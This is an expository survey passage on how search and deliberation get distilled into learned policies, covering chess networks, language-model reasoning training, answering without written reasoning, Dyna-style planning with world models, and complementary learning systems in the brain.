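| Original probability of the right move | Wrong positions | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 390 | none |
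| 5–15% | 1,345 | about 4% |
| 15–30% | 2,897 | about 21–22% |
| Above 30% | 2,208 | about 41% |

The training rule explains much of this pattern. The network learns only about moves that it tries, and it tries improbable moves rarely. Averaged over many games, and leaving aside a correction for how the moves are sampled, the push on a move's logit is proportional to

π(a) [A(a) − Ā]

where Ā is the policy's average advantage. If two moves are equally good but the policy gives one a probability of 0.30 and the other 0.02, the first gets 15 times as strong a push. It also has less ground to make up. Where fine-tuning succeeded, the wrong move had typically led the right one by 6.5 percentage points, compared with 24 points where it failed. The penalty doesn't help with neglected moves, because it preserves only what the original policy already favoured.

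Distillation from search therefore limits what later practice can achieve. The network learned from the visit shares to spread its probability over several reasonable moves, and self-play starts from this spread. A search could find a neglected move by calculating its consequences, but a policy that learns from its own games has to play the move first, and it has few chances to do so in 2,000 training steps.

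### Looking ahead inside the network

A network without an external search may still perform something like a search internally. A transformer processes the board through a series of layers, so earlier layers could identify candidate moves and later layers could compute their consequences. Ruoss and colleagues tested smaller networks with equal numbers of parameters and found that puzzle accuracy rose, though not steadily, from 54.7 per cent with two layers to 81.3 per cent with 16, and was no higher with 32. This result is compatible with internal look-ahead, but more layers could also improve pattern recognition.

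*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports more direct evidence of look-ahead in an earlier Leela network with 15 layers. The study selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black must capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, h4 should matter to its choice of the knight move.

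To test this, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as adding a piece, that altered the best move. They then copied the network's internal numbers for one square from the altered position into its calculation for the original. In the tenth layer, doing this for the destination square of the player's second move typically had an effect large enough to reduce the probability of the correct first move from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Doing it for most other squares had much less effect. The researchers also found a component that often carries information from the destination of the second move back to that of the first. A simple predictor trained to read the second move from the network's internal numbers was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of predictor on an untrained network.

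These experiments demonstrate look-ahead along one line of play, in puzzles chosen because they seemed to require it, whereas a search compares several lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the Leela network considers alternative sequences of moves and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines the network that Miłosz and colleagues later fine-tuned, and finds that it processes different candidate moves largely in parallel. The network can still favour the wrong move when checkmate is available immediately. In one such position, it gave the mating queen move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. The paper traces this error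 to the network giving too much weight to defence.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found similar failures in the smaller network by converting the representation at each layer into a choice of move, as if the calculation had stopped there. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the winning move appeared at an intermediate layer but the final output was a different move. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues described was working normally in these positions. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent of cases the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal activity to counteract a preference for safe play in the later layers, it recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost solutions.

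Although the late layers cause some errors, they make the network much stronger overall. Moves read out after layer 10 played at a rating of 1082, while the complete network reached 2268. A preference for safety presumably helps in most games and hurts in the rare positions that call for a sacrifice. The visit shares that the network was trained to match cannot be responsible for these particular mistakes, because Sandmann and colleagues found that a search of the same positions would put almost all of its weight on the winning move. Miłosz and colleagues conjecture that their self-play training corrects such overrides, but they did not examine the layers of the fine-tuned network to check.

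In 97 per cent of these puzzles, the network's value output was higher after the winning move than after the move the network chose. A one-move search compares these values, which helps to explain why it still improves networks that can look further ahead internally. The look-ahead is only one influence on the policy, and a stored preference can outweigh it.

The student thus appears to store both ready-made answers and a short search, although the evidence is stronger that it follows one line than that it compares several. Its look-ahead is also limited. Before fine-tuning, the larger Leela network solved 98.8 per cent of mates in two, 92.6 per cent of mates in three, 77.2 per cent of mates in four and 58.0 per cent of mates in five. Longer solutions offer more chances for error, but their first moves also seem harder to find. A mate in five becomes a mate in four after one correct move,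 so if the resulting positions are about as hard as the mate-in-four puzzles, the network finds the first move of a mate in five only about 75 per cent of the time. MCTS can run more simulations when a position is difficult, whereas the network always makes a single pass through the same 15 layers.

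## Language models trained on their own reasoning

A chess network has to choose its move in one pass through its layers, but a language model can compute for longer by writing. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can write down an intermediate result and use it later. Researchers call such text a chain of thought. Writing one amounts to search when the model compares several approaches, though it often follows only one.

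Researchers use "distillation" for several kinds of training on written reasoning. A language model can learn to reason better by training on its own successful attempts, or a smaller model can learn to write reasoning like a larger one's. In both cases the trained model still writes out its reasoning before it answers. Distillation replaces this deliberation with an immediate response only if the model learns to give the answers without writing the reasoning.

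### Learning from successful attempts

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) modelled their method, STaR, on expert iteration. They started with the 6-billion-parameter language model GPT-J, a handful of worked examples, and thousands of questions with known answers but no worked solutions. GPT-J wrote out its reasoning and an answer to each question. The researchers kept the reasoning that led to correct answers and trained GPT-J on it. The improved model then tried the questions again, and the researchers repeated the cycle until accuracy stopped rising.

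The filter checks the answer but not the reasoning, so lucky guesses get through. When the researchers sampled more varied attempts, more of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning, and the students trained on them did worse. The model also learns nothing from a question it never gets right. For those questions, Zelikman and colleagues told GPT-J the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. They removed this hint from the training text, as if GPT-J had worked out the answer unaided.

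On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6 per cent with worked examples in its prompt and 60.0 per cent after training to answer directly. The loop raised its score to 68.8 per cent, or 72.5 per cent with the hints. GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73.0 per cent after training to answer directly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-J reached only 10.7 per cent using the loop with hints, compared with 5.8 per cent after training to answer directly. The loop improved the model's reasoning, but the model still had to reason through each new question.

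In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a similar loop on a much larger scale. Its language model R1-Zero wrote a group of answers to each question, and a program gave each answer a reward r, mainly for being correct. Reinforcement learning then made an answer more or less probable according to its advantage within the group:

A = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r

If two of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and the others 0, the correct ones have an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the network learns nothing from them, as in STaR. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. It also deliberated more, producing longer reasoning.

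### Copying a larger language model

DeepSeek also collected about 600,000 worked solutions from its large language model, discarding those that were wrong or hard to read, and added about 200,000 examples of other tasks. It then trained smaller language models to reproduce this text token by token, without reinforcement learning. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6 per cent on the same competition. The same starting network scored 47.0 per cent when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead.

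As in the Hex experiment, the student did better with a strong teacher than with reward alone, although the comparison leaves out the computation used to train the teacher. The student still writes long chains of reasoning, so it saves computation only because its smaller network needs less for each token. It may also pick up traits of its teacher that a reader could not find in the text.

### Does the training add abilities or concentrate them?

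A language model that solves a problem with probability p in one attempt will solve it at least once in N independent attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p is 0.10, sixteen attempts contain a correct answer 81 per cent of the time. Choosing the best of N attempts therefore improves results, but it takes N times as much computation and some way of recognising a good answer. Training on the successful attempts can move much of this performance into a single attempt. If the student learned perfectly from them, the probability of each piece of reasoning x that leads to a correct answer would change from π(x) to

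π′(x) = π(x) / p

and the probability of all other reasoning would fall to zero. In 2024 Huang and colleagues named this kind of self-improvement sharpening. It makes good reasoning more probable, but reasoning that had no chance of appearing before still has none.

Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning on reasoning mostly makes language models more likely to find solutions they could already reach with many attempts. In their tests, the trained models solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt, but the originals caught up and often overtook them when both had hundreds.

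For example, suppose a language model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent, and training changes these rates to 90 and 0 per cent. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained version would solve only one. Self-play similarly neglected improbable chess moves. Yue and colleagues found that copying a stronger teacher, by contrast, could extend the range of problems a student solved.

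Liu, Diao and colleagues reached a different conclusion in the same year. They trained a small language model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, and it learned to solve some problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts it made. The two results are compatible if short training mainly concentrates existing abilities and longer, more varied training adds new ones. The disagreement is also partly about what counts as an ability, because a solution that appears once in a million attempts is in some sense already there but too rare to use.

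The formula for sharpening treats each problem separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for all of them. In STaR's experiments on addition without hints, GPT-J generally became good at adding numbers of one length only after it had mastered shorter ones. When its training included hints and some longer sums, it solved many problems with nine and ten digits, lengths not included in that training. Success on easier problems had made solutions to harder ones more likely. Repeated sharpening can therefore produce abilities that were almost absent at the start, as long as the model can solve some of the problems at every stage.

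### A teacher that has seen the answer

Giving the teacher more information can also help a student get past the limits of its own attempts. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used one language model as both teacher and student. Only the teacher has a demonstration of the task in its prompt. The student writes a response, and at each token the teacher calculates its own probabilities for that token, given the demonstration and the student's text so far. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

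One version of the training target is

Σ q(u) log[q(u) / p(u)]

where p(u) is the student's probability that the next token is u and q(u) is the teacher's. The gradient for each token's logit is p − q, just as it was p − π when AlphaGo Zero learned from visit shares. A reward scores the whole response at once, but this method corrects every token, including those in a failed attempt.

As with STaR's hints, the teacher sees the answer, but here the student learns from text it wrote itself instead of text the teacher wrote, which reduces distribution shift. Shenfeld and colleagues report that the language model learned new tasks more accurately, and lost much less of its existing abilities, than with ordinary training on demonstrations.

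The teacher's advantage over the student is the extra information in its prompt, so it does not have to think for longer. It may therefore assign high probability to a step that the student cannot predict. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) describes four kinds of teacher prompt, containing a full solution, a hint about strategy, a general direction or only the category of the problem. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the method treats the teacher's prediction at each token as the complete solution, rather than just a direction for improvement.

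### Turning board-game searches into text

In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) combined this method with tree search. They argue that when a language model generates its own training material, the quality of that material depends on the model's current errors, so they instead used material from MuZero-family programs that had learned Connect Four and three other board games by self-play.

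At each position, a program ran 50 simulations and recorded its chosen move, the alternatives, their values and some continuations. The researchers replayed these continuations under the game's rules, discarded any records that failed this check, and turned the rest into short explanations. An explanation might describe the chosen move, one alternative and an opponent's reply. The teacher's input included the explanation, while the student's contained only the rules, the position and the legal moves. A fifth of the 15,600 examples were questions about the position itself, such as which moves were legal.

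As a control, the researchers replaced the search with a fixed-rule bot and kept the rest of the training the same. They also trained students simply to copy the search explanations. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, none of which involved board games.

| Student | Before training | Copying explanations | Rule bot | Search records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 30.3 | 33.9 | 36.6 |
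| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 48.3 | 46.8 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 74.9 | 75.4 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 20.2 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

The smallest Qwen student gained 12.5 points, but 9.8 of them came with the rule bot, so search can account for only 2.7. Training on games with more varied rules raised its score to 39.2, an improvement about as large as the one search made over the rule bot. The other students gained little or nothing in mathematics. Qwen3-4B-Base had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so some of its improvement may have come from learning to work through a problem and present an answer properly.

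The evidence for search is somewhat better in games. On 15 games not used in training, the same student's win rate rose from 15 to 45 per cent after training with search, and to 35 per cent after training with the rule bot. For Llama, search and the rule bot produced identical win rates. Copying explanations cut the win rate of Qwen3-8B with thinking on from 53.7 to 16.4 per cent, largely because the student began to make illegal moves. Learning from corrections to its own text instead raised the win rate to 62.7 per cent. The student runs no tree search when it plays, but it still writes out its reasoning.

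### Leaving out the reasoning

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tried to train a language model to answer without writing out intermediate steps. They first had Llama-2-70B-chat answer questions by slower methods, such as rephrasing the question first or judging two texts on several criteria separately. They had no answer key, so they sampled several answers to each question and kept the majority answer. For the judging task, they kept a verdict only if it stayed the same when the two texts swapped places. They then discarded the intermediate text and trained the same model on the questions and final answers.

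| Task | Direct answer | With intermediate text | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Questions with biased wording | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Judging texts (agreement with people) | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

The student could outperform its teacher partly because its training answers were filtered by majority vote. The majority answer is right more often than a single attempt if correct answers agree and wrong ones differ. In the last-letter task, the student scored 87.5 per cent when trained without this filter. That was still much better than its teacher, presumably because the teacher's scattered errors contained no consistent pattern to learn. Training on direct answers with the filter gave 69.5 per cent, so the slower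 method also helped.

Token use fell most in judging, from about 2,100 tokens per decision for the teacher to four for the student. In the last-letter task the student still wrote about 25 tokens, so it may have kept some brief reasoning.

The method failed completely on school mathematics. About 43 per cent of the answers in the training set were wrong, but that probably doesn't explain the whole failure, because GPT-J had scored only 5.8 per cent when trained on correct answers to the same kind of problem. The student gets little information from a final number about the calculation behind it, and has to learn to do that calculation within its layers. Yu and colleagues mention that another group had more success by removing the written steps gradually, though the results were still worse than with written reasoning.

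### Current performance without written reasoning

More recent language models can solve such problems without writing anything down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post from September 2026, reports tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to begin its reply with the final answer. The post gives these results, among others:

| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chains of up to ten look-ups | 100% |
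| Causal reasoning | 100% |
| School mathematics (GSM1k) | 97% |
| Chess puzzles | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 77% |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 55% |
| Sudoku | 31% |
| Crosswords | 24% |
| Computing hashes | 20% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 15% |

Such results can be summarised as a time horizon, which is how long people need for the problems that a language model solves half the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra on competition mathematics without written reasoning. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI language model, was 3.6 minutes. Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data. Across a wider range of tasks, the September post puts Astra's horizon between eight minutes and an hour. This estimate is rough because many of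 the tests were too easy for Astra, and the calculation had to include ten imaginary sets of longer problems on which the model was assumed to score zero.

These tests do not show how Astra acquired the ability. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to reason in writing. That practice may have improved its immediate answers too, but other changes to the network or its training data may also have improved them. How much computation Astra does before the first token is also uncertain. The news site Forkast reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, in which a network passes its internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, treats the details of its architecture as rumour. If the report is correct, Astra may deliberate internally even when it writes no reasoning.

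The time a problem takes people is an unreliable guide to whether a model can solve it without writing out its reasoning. Without writing, Astra solves about half of the competition mathematics problems that take people 15 to 24 minutes, but it also fails half of the KenKen puzzles that take people only 15 to 30 seconds. In KenKen and sudoku, every number restricts where the others can go, and a solver may have to try a number and take it back. A network with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps, and complexity theorists have reasons to think that some planning problems require more. However, a chain of ten look-ups also consists of dependent steps, and Astra made no mistakes on those.

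Astra did better when the testers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after the question. Its score rose by about 12 percentage points in competition mathematics and by about four in computing hashes. The numbers contained no information about the problem, but they gave the network more positions at which to compute before answering. Some of the benefit of a longer text therefore comes from the extra computation rather than the text's content.

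## Dyna: training on simulated experience

A tree search or a written chain of thought gives the student a better answer to copy. Dyna gives the student simulated experience instead, and the student learns from it by the same rule that it applies to real experience. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*, introduced the method, which psychologists have since used to explain some human choices. The simplest version, Dyna-Q, keeps a table of action values and a second table that serves as its model. It repeats four steps:

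1. Choose an action a in the current state s, usually the one with the highest stored value, and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
2. Update Q(s,a) with the Q-learning rule.
3. Record in the model that action a in state s led to r and s′.
4. Do the following n times: pick at random a state visited before and an action tried there, look up the reward and next state in the model, and apply the Q-learning rule to them.

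Without the last two steps, this is ordinary Q-learning. The agent makes the simulated updates between actions, so they need not delay a choice. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* describes learning in such an agent as a way of "compiling planning results".

### A corridor with five states

Suppose an agent walks along a corridor of five states and can only move forward. Leaving state 5 earns a reward of 1, and the other moves earn nothing. All values start at 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the learning rate is 1, so each update replaces the old value.

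On the first walk, the agent updates states 1 to 4 while the value of the next state is still 0, so their values stay at 0. Only the value of state 5 changes, to 1. The model now contains all five transitions, which is enough to work out every value. The order of the simulated updates determines how much of this information reaches the cached values.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
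|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the real walk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After a forward sweep (1 to 5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After a backward sweep (5 to 1) | 0.6561 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Each sweep starts from the values after the real walk and makes five updates. The forward sweep wastes most of them, because it updates states 1, 2 and 3 before the next state has any value to pass back. Repeated forward sweeps would need 16 updates to get all the values right. Random draws would need 20 on average, since only one of the five transitions is useful at any moment. An agent that did not simulate would have to walk the corridor four more times.

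Prioritized sweeping finds a good update order automatically. When a state's value changes, the algorithm looks up which states lead to it and calculates the reward prediction error for each. If the error's absolute value is above a threshold, the algorithm adds the state and action to a queue, and it always updates the entry with the largest expected change first. In the corridor, the change in state 5 puts state 4 in the queue with a priority of 0.9. Updating state 4 then adds state 3 with a priority of 0.81, and so on, so four updates are enough. With a threshold of 0.75, the algorithm would stop after state 3, because the change in state 2 would be only 0.729.

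In grid mazes, prioritized sweeping often finds the best route five to ten times faster than random draws. However, a large change in value does not always affect what the agent does. A later theory of replay in the hippocampus instead ranks updates by gain and need.

### Results in a maze

Sutton tested Dyna in a six-by-nine grid maze with barriers. The agent received a reward of 1 at the goal and then returned to the start. In Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, agents made 0, 10 or 100 simulated updates for every real step. With 100, they had generally found the shortest path by the fourth trip. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a textbook chapter, gives results for Dyna-Q in a similar maze. Without simulation, the agent needed about 25 trips to reach near-optimal performance. It needed five trips with five simulated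 updates per step, and three trips with 50.

The policies halfway through the second trip explain the difference. Without simulation, the agent had learned which way to go from only one square, the one next to the goal. With 100 simulated updates per step, it had worked backwards from the goal to learn much of the route while it was still wandering near the start.

Dyna needs less experience here but uses more computation. With 50 simulated updates per step, it makes 51 times as many updates as Q-learning in the same number of steps. The comparison also somewhat overstates Dyna's advantage, because Q-learning passes reward back only one step at a time. A rule that passed it back several steps at once would learn faster without a model.

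### How Dyna differs from search, imitation and replay

A program that searches when it has to choose an action concentrates on the current state and, after acting, often discards the values it computed. This makes sense in chess, where most positions never recur. Dyna spreads its computation over many states and stores the results, which is better for an agent that has to respond quickly or often returns to the same states.

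Each update in Dyna looks only one step ahead. Sutton describes this kind of planning as a series of shallow searches that eventually gives the same result as an arbitrarily deep one. In the corridor, the backward sweep gives state 1 the value 0.6561, the same value a search five steps deep would have found. *Planning by Incremental Dynamic Programming* adds that this guarantee applies to tasks small enough for the values to be stored in a table. In larger tasks, the result also depends on how well a network can learn the values.

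In expert iteration, the student copies the search's choices, so the search has to choose better than the student. Dyna doesn't require this, because its student learns from the outcomes of simulated actions instead of copying them, and Dyna-Q picks those actions at random. For each action, the model predicts a reward and a next state, and the update target combines that reward with the student's stored value for the next state. Repeated updates improve the policy by making the stored values consistent with the model and with one another.

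Experience replay, a common technique in deep reinforcement learning, needs no model. The agent stores real transitions in a buffer and trains its network on random samples from it. DeepMind's deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari games from the screen, kept roughly the last million. Replay lets the agent learn from each experience many times, and random sampling keeps a run of similar transitions from dominating training.

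Dyna-Q's model is so simple that learning from its simulated steps is almost the same as replaying stored experience. Its table returns the last observed outcome of an action, so each simulated step repeats a real one. Replaying the stored corridor transitions in reverse would produce the same values as the backward sweep. So an agent that learns faster by replaying its past does not necessarily have a model.

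The methods differ when the world changes, because the table keeps only the latest outcome while the buffer still contains old ones. They also differ when the model is a network that can predict the results of actions the agent has never tried. Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), a widely used descendant of Dyna, combines the two methods by picking real states from a replay buffer and simulating short sequences from them.

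### How errors in the model reach the student

Suppose that state 1 of the corridor also has a side door that leads back to state 1, but the model wrongly predicts that it leads to state 5. A simulated update gives the door a value of 0.9, compared with 0.6561 for walking on, so the agent takes the door and ends up where it started. The real update lowers the door's value only to 0.81, because it uses the highest stored value in state 1, which is the door's own 0.9. But the agent also corrects the model, and three simulated updates then lower the door's value to 0.59, so the agent walks on.

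A single experience may not correct a network that has generalised badly. If it doesn't, the next simulated update would put the door's value back to 0.9. With ten simulated updates for every real one, the false simulated experience would have more influence on the value than the real experience.

The opposite error can last even with a table. If the door really leads to state 5 but the model has it leading back to state 1, the door's stored value is 0.59. The agent prefers to walk on, so it can discover the mistake only through occasional random actions. More planning doesn't help, because every simulated update uses the same wrong entry.

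Sutton tested both situations in mazes that changed. In one maze, a barrier closed the short path after 1,000 steps and a longer path opened. Dyna-Q reliably found the new path after about 800 more steps. An earlier version of Dyna, which stored its policy separately from its values, earned almost no further reward. In the other maze, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps while the old route stayed open, and ordinary Dyna-Q never found the shortcut.

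A modified agent, Dyna-Q+, did. It adds a bonus to the reward in its updates,

κ√τ

where τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried the action in reality and κ is a small constant. With κ = 0.005, and ignoring bonuses elsewhere, the neglected door would become more attractive than walking on after 173 steps. Simulated updates pass the bonus back through earlier states, so the agent can follow a long route to test a distant action. This exploration has a price. Dyna-Q+ earned slightly less than Dyna-Q before the shortcut opened, and in a world that never changed it would eventually do worse.

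The student can also inherit the model's errors about reward. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, investigated why MBPO did well on one collection of simulated robot tasks but no better than a random policy on seven tasks from another. In a task where a humanoid has to stand up, MBPO's model predicted rewards close to zero even when the real rewards were much higher. One network predicted both the next state and the reward, and the difference in scale between them kept it from learning the reward properly. Most of the training data were simulated, so these false rewards made the cached values far too low.

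Rescaling the two predictions solved this problem. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also had the network predict the next state directly instead of the change from the current one. With both changes, MBPO outperformed the same learning algorithm without simulated data on five of the seven tasks. The simulated sequences in these experiments were only one step long, so the original failure did not require errors to build up over multiple steps.

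In longer simulations, errors do build up. *Counter-Dyna* (2026), which applies the method to heating and cooling in buildings, mentions this as the reason for keeping simulated sequences short. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, derived a limit on the damage. If J is the total discounted reward that a policy earns in the world and Ĵ the total that the model predicts, then

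|J − Ĵ| ≤ ε₁ / (1 − γ) + ε₂ · γR(1 + P) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γF(1 + P))]

ε₁ is the model's largest error in predicting a reward, and ε₂ is its largest error in predicting a next state. F, R and P measure how sharply the next state, the reward and the policy's action can change when their inputs change slightly. The formula applies to deterministic worlds, and only if γF(1 + P) is less than 1.

With γ = 0.9, F = 0.8, R = 1 and P = 0.25, the formula multiplies a reward error by 10 and a next-state error by 112.5. A next-state error can do more harm because the model then predicts every later state from the wrong one. Halving F reduces the next-state multiplier to about 20. These are worst cases, but in 525 test configurations the actual difference was typically about 1.5 per cent of the limit.

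Timor and colleagues also distinguish random errors in reward from systematic ones. For a student that learns by REINFORCE, random errors that average zero make training noisier. Running more simulations reduces this noise but does not remove a consistent bias.

### Agents trained inside learned worlds

Dyna's table cannot represent a world the agent sees through a camera or on a screen. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) with the first system to learn at scale in an imagined version of such a world. They trained a controller entirely inside a learned model of a task in VizDoom, a three-dimensional shooting game, and the controller then worked in the real game without further training.

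The Dreamer agents developed this approach. As in MuZero, a network turns each image into a list of numbers and predicts the next list and the reward. The policy then acts inside this model, producing imagined sequences that train both the policy and a value network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the target for the value at each imagined step t:

G(t) = r(t) + γ[(1 − λ)v(t+1) + λG(t+1)]

If λ is 0, the target is the reward plus the stored value v of the next state, much as in Dyna-Q. If λ is 1, the target includes all the imagined rewards up to the end of the sequence, so one imagined walk along the corridor would give state 1 a target of 0.6561. Dreamer typically uses a λ between 0 and 1. When it acts in the real world, it follows its policy without planning.

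*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version of Dreamer, which learned a wide variety of tasks with the same settings. Like Dyna, this version alternated between imagined and real experience. According to an interview on the podcast TalkRL, the earlier Dreamers used new data from the real environment to fill gaps in the model.

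Dreamer 4 learned without this correction. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft, without access to the game. It first learned to predict what would happen next in the recordings, then to imitate the players and predict rewards. Finally, it improved its policy by reinforcement learning inside its learned model of the game.

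Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent of 1,000 hour-long test games and found diamonds in 0.7 per cent. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond. A language model that could process images, fine-tuned to imitate the same players, made the pickaxe in 11 per cent of games. The two systems use different networks, but practice in imagination also improved Dreamer 4 over its own earlier, purely imitative policy, especially on the harder goals.

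Dreamer 4 could not discover its model's mistakes by acting in the game, so Hafner and colleagues trained the model's predictions on ordinary stretches of play rather than on selected successes, to avoid making it too optimistic. They also penalised the policy for departing too far from the behaviour it had learned from people. To test the model, a person tried 16 tasks inside it and completed 14. However, the model's memory covered only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

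Newer world models are more versatile but still make such errors. gen-ai.news' *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (2026) reports that Genie 4 simulates 3D worlds with sound and talking characters in real time, but shows visible flaws in longer sessions.

Training on simulated experience can also improve planning instead of replacing it. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, trained a network to improve whole sequences of actions by testing them in a learned model. The network needs nine simulated sequences per decision, compared with 9,000 for the strongest conventional method. In a test where the agent had to find the doorway between two rooms, it reached distant goals 94.0 per cent of the time with one world model, compared with 53.3 per cent for the next-best planner. With a second world model, the figures were 99.3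 and 92.7 per cent.

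## Hippocampus and neocortex: complementary learning systems

Dyna-Q can record the result of one step in its table without changing any other entry. A neural network keeps all its knowledge in the same connections, so learning one new fact can damage the rest. According to complementary learning systems theory, the brain avoids this problem with two memory systems. The hippocampus stores an episode almost immediately and later reactivates it many times. Each reactivation slightly changes the connections of the neocortex, until the neocortex can produce the memory without the hippocampus. Researchers call this gradual change systems consolidation.

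McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, set out the theory and described the hippocampus as the teacher of the neocortex. They started from a puzzle about amnesia. After an operation removed large parts of the hippocampal system on both sides of his brain, a patient known as HM had great difficulty forming new memories of events. He also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but he seemed to remember the more distant past normally. The puzzle was why the neocortex, if it can hold memories of events, doesn't store them directly.

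### Teaching a network about penguins

McClelland and colleagues looked for an answer in artificial networks. They repeated a simulation by the psychologist David Rumelhart, in which a network learns facts about plants and animals. Given a concept and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", the network should output every correct completion, in this case "grow", "move" and "fly". Training presents the facts in a mixed order and slightly adjusts the connections after each one to reduce the error.

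After 200 passes through the facts, the network represented plants differently from animals. After 500, it also separated trees from flowers and birds from fish. Similar concepts had acquired similar internal representations because they required similar answers, and this allowed the network to generalise. After learning just one fact about sparrows, that they are birds, it also correctly answered other questions about them when the answer was the same for robins and canaries.

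The researchers then taught the network that a penguin is a bird that can swim but cannot fly. In focused training, the network saw only the penguin facts, over and over. It learned them quickly, but it began to treat all animals, and to some extent plants, as swimmers that cannot fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, because a penguin can do everything a fish can, but its answers about other birds became much worse. In interleaved training, the few penguin facts were mixed in with the old ones. With the same learning rate, the network took much longer to learn about penguins but hardly lost any of its other knowledge.

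Psychologists call such severe overwriting catastrophic interference. It was even worse in an earlier simulation by McCloskey and Cohen, in which a network memorised word pairs, such as "locomotive" and "dishtowel", and then had to learn new partners for the same first words, such as "banana" for "locomotive". People who do this can still recall more than half of the first list after mastering the second, but the network forgot virtually all of the first list before it got anything on the second right.

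A network can avoid interference by using separate units for each fact, but then what it learns about robins doesn't help it with sparrows. Sharing units lets the network apply knowledge to new cases, but also allows new learning to damage old knowledge, which is why the theory needs two systems. In the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, about 0.5 to 1 per cent of neurons respond to a given experience, so even similar episodes can have almost separate representations. In the entorhinal cortex, which supplies the hippocampus with its input, an estimated 7 to 10 per cent of neurons respond.

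### Why the neocortex learns slowly

McClelland and colleagues also give a statistical reason for slow learning. Suppose the strength w of a connection should reflect how strongly two neurons tend to be active together. A rule of the same form as Q-learning can estimate this:

w ← w + α(x − w)

Here x is the product of the two neurons' activities in the latest experience, and α is the learning rate. If α is 1, w reflects only the last experience. With a smaller α, it becomes a running average of many. If the experiences are independent and x has variance σ², the variance of w settles at

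σ²α / (2 − α)

This is about 5 per cent of σ² when α is 0.1, and 0.5 per cent when α is 0.01. But if the true average changes, w takes about 7 experiences to move halfway to the new value when α is 0.1, and 69 when α is 0.01. Slow learning also helps networks with several layers, because the best change to one connection depends on the strength of the others, so large changes made all at once can undo one another.

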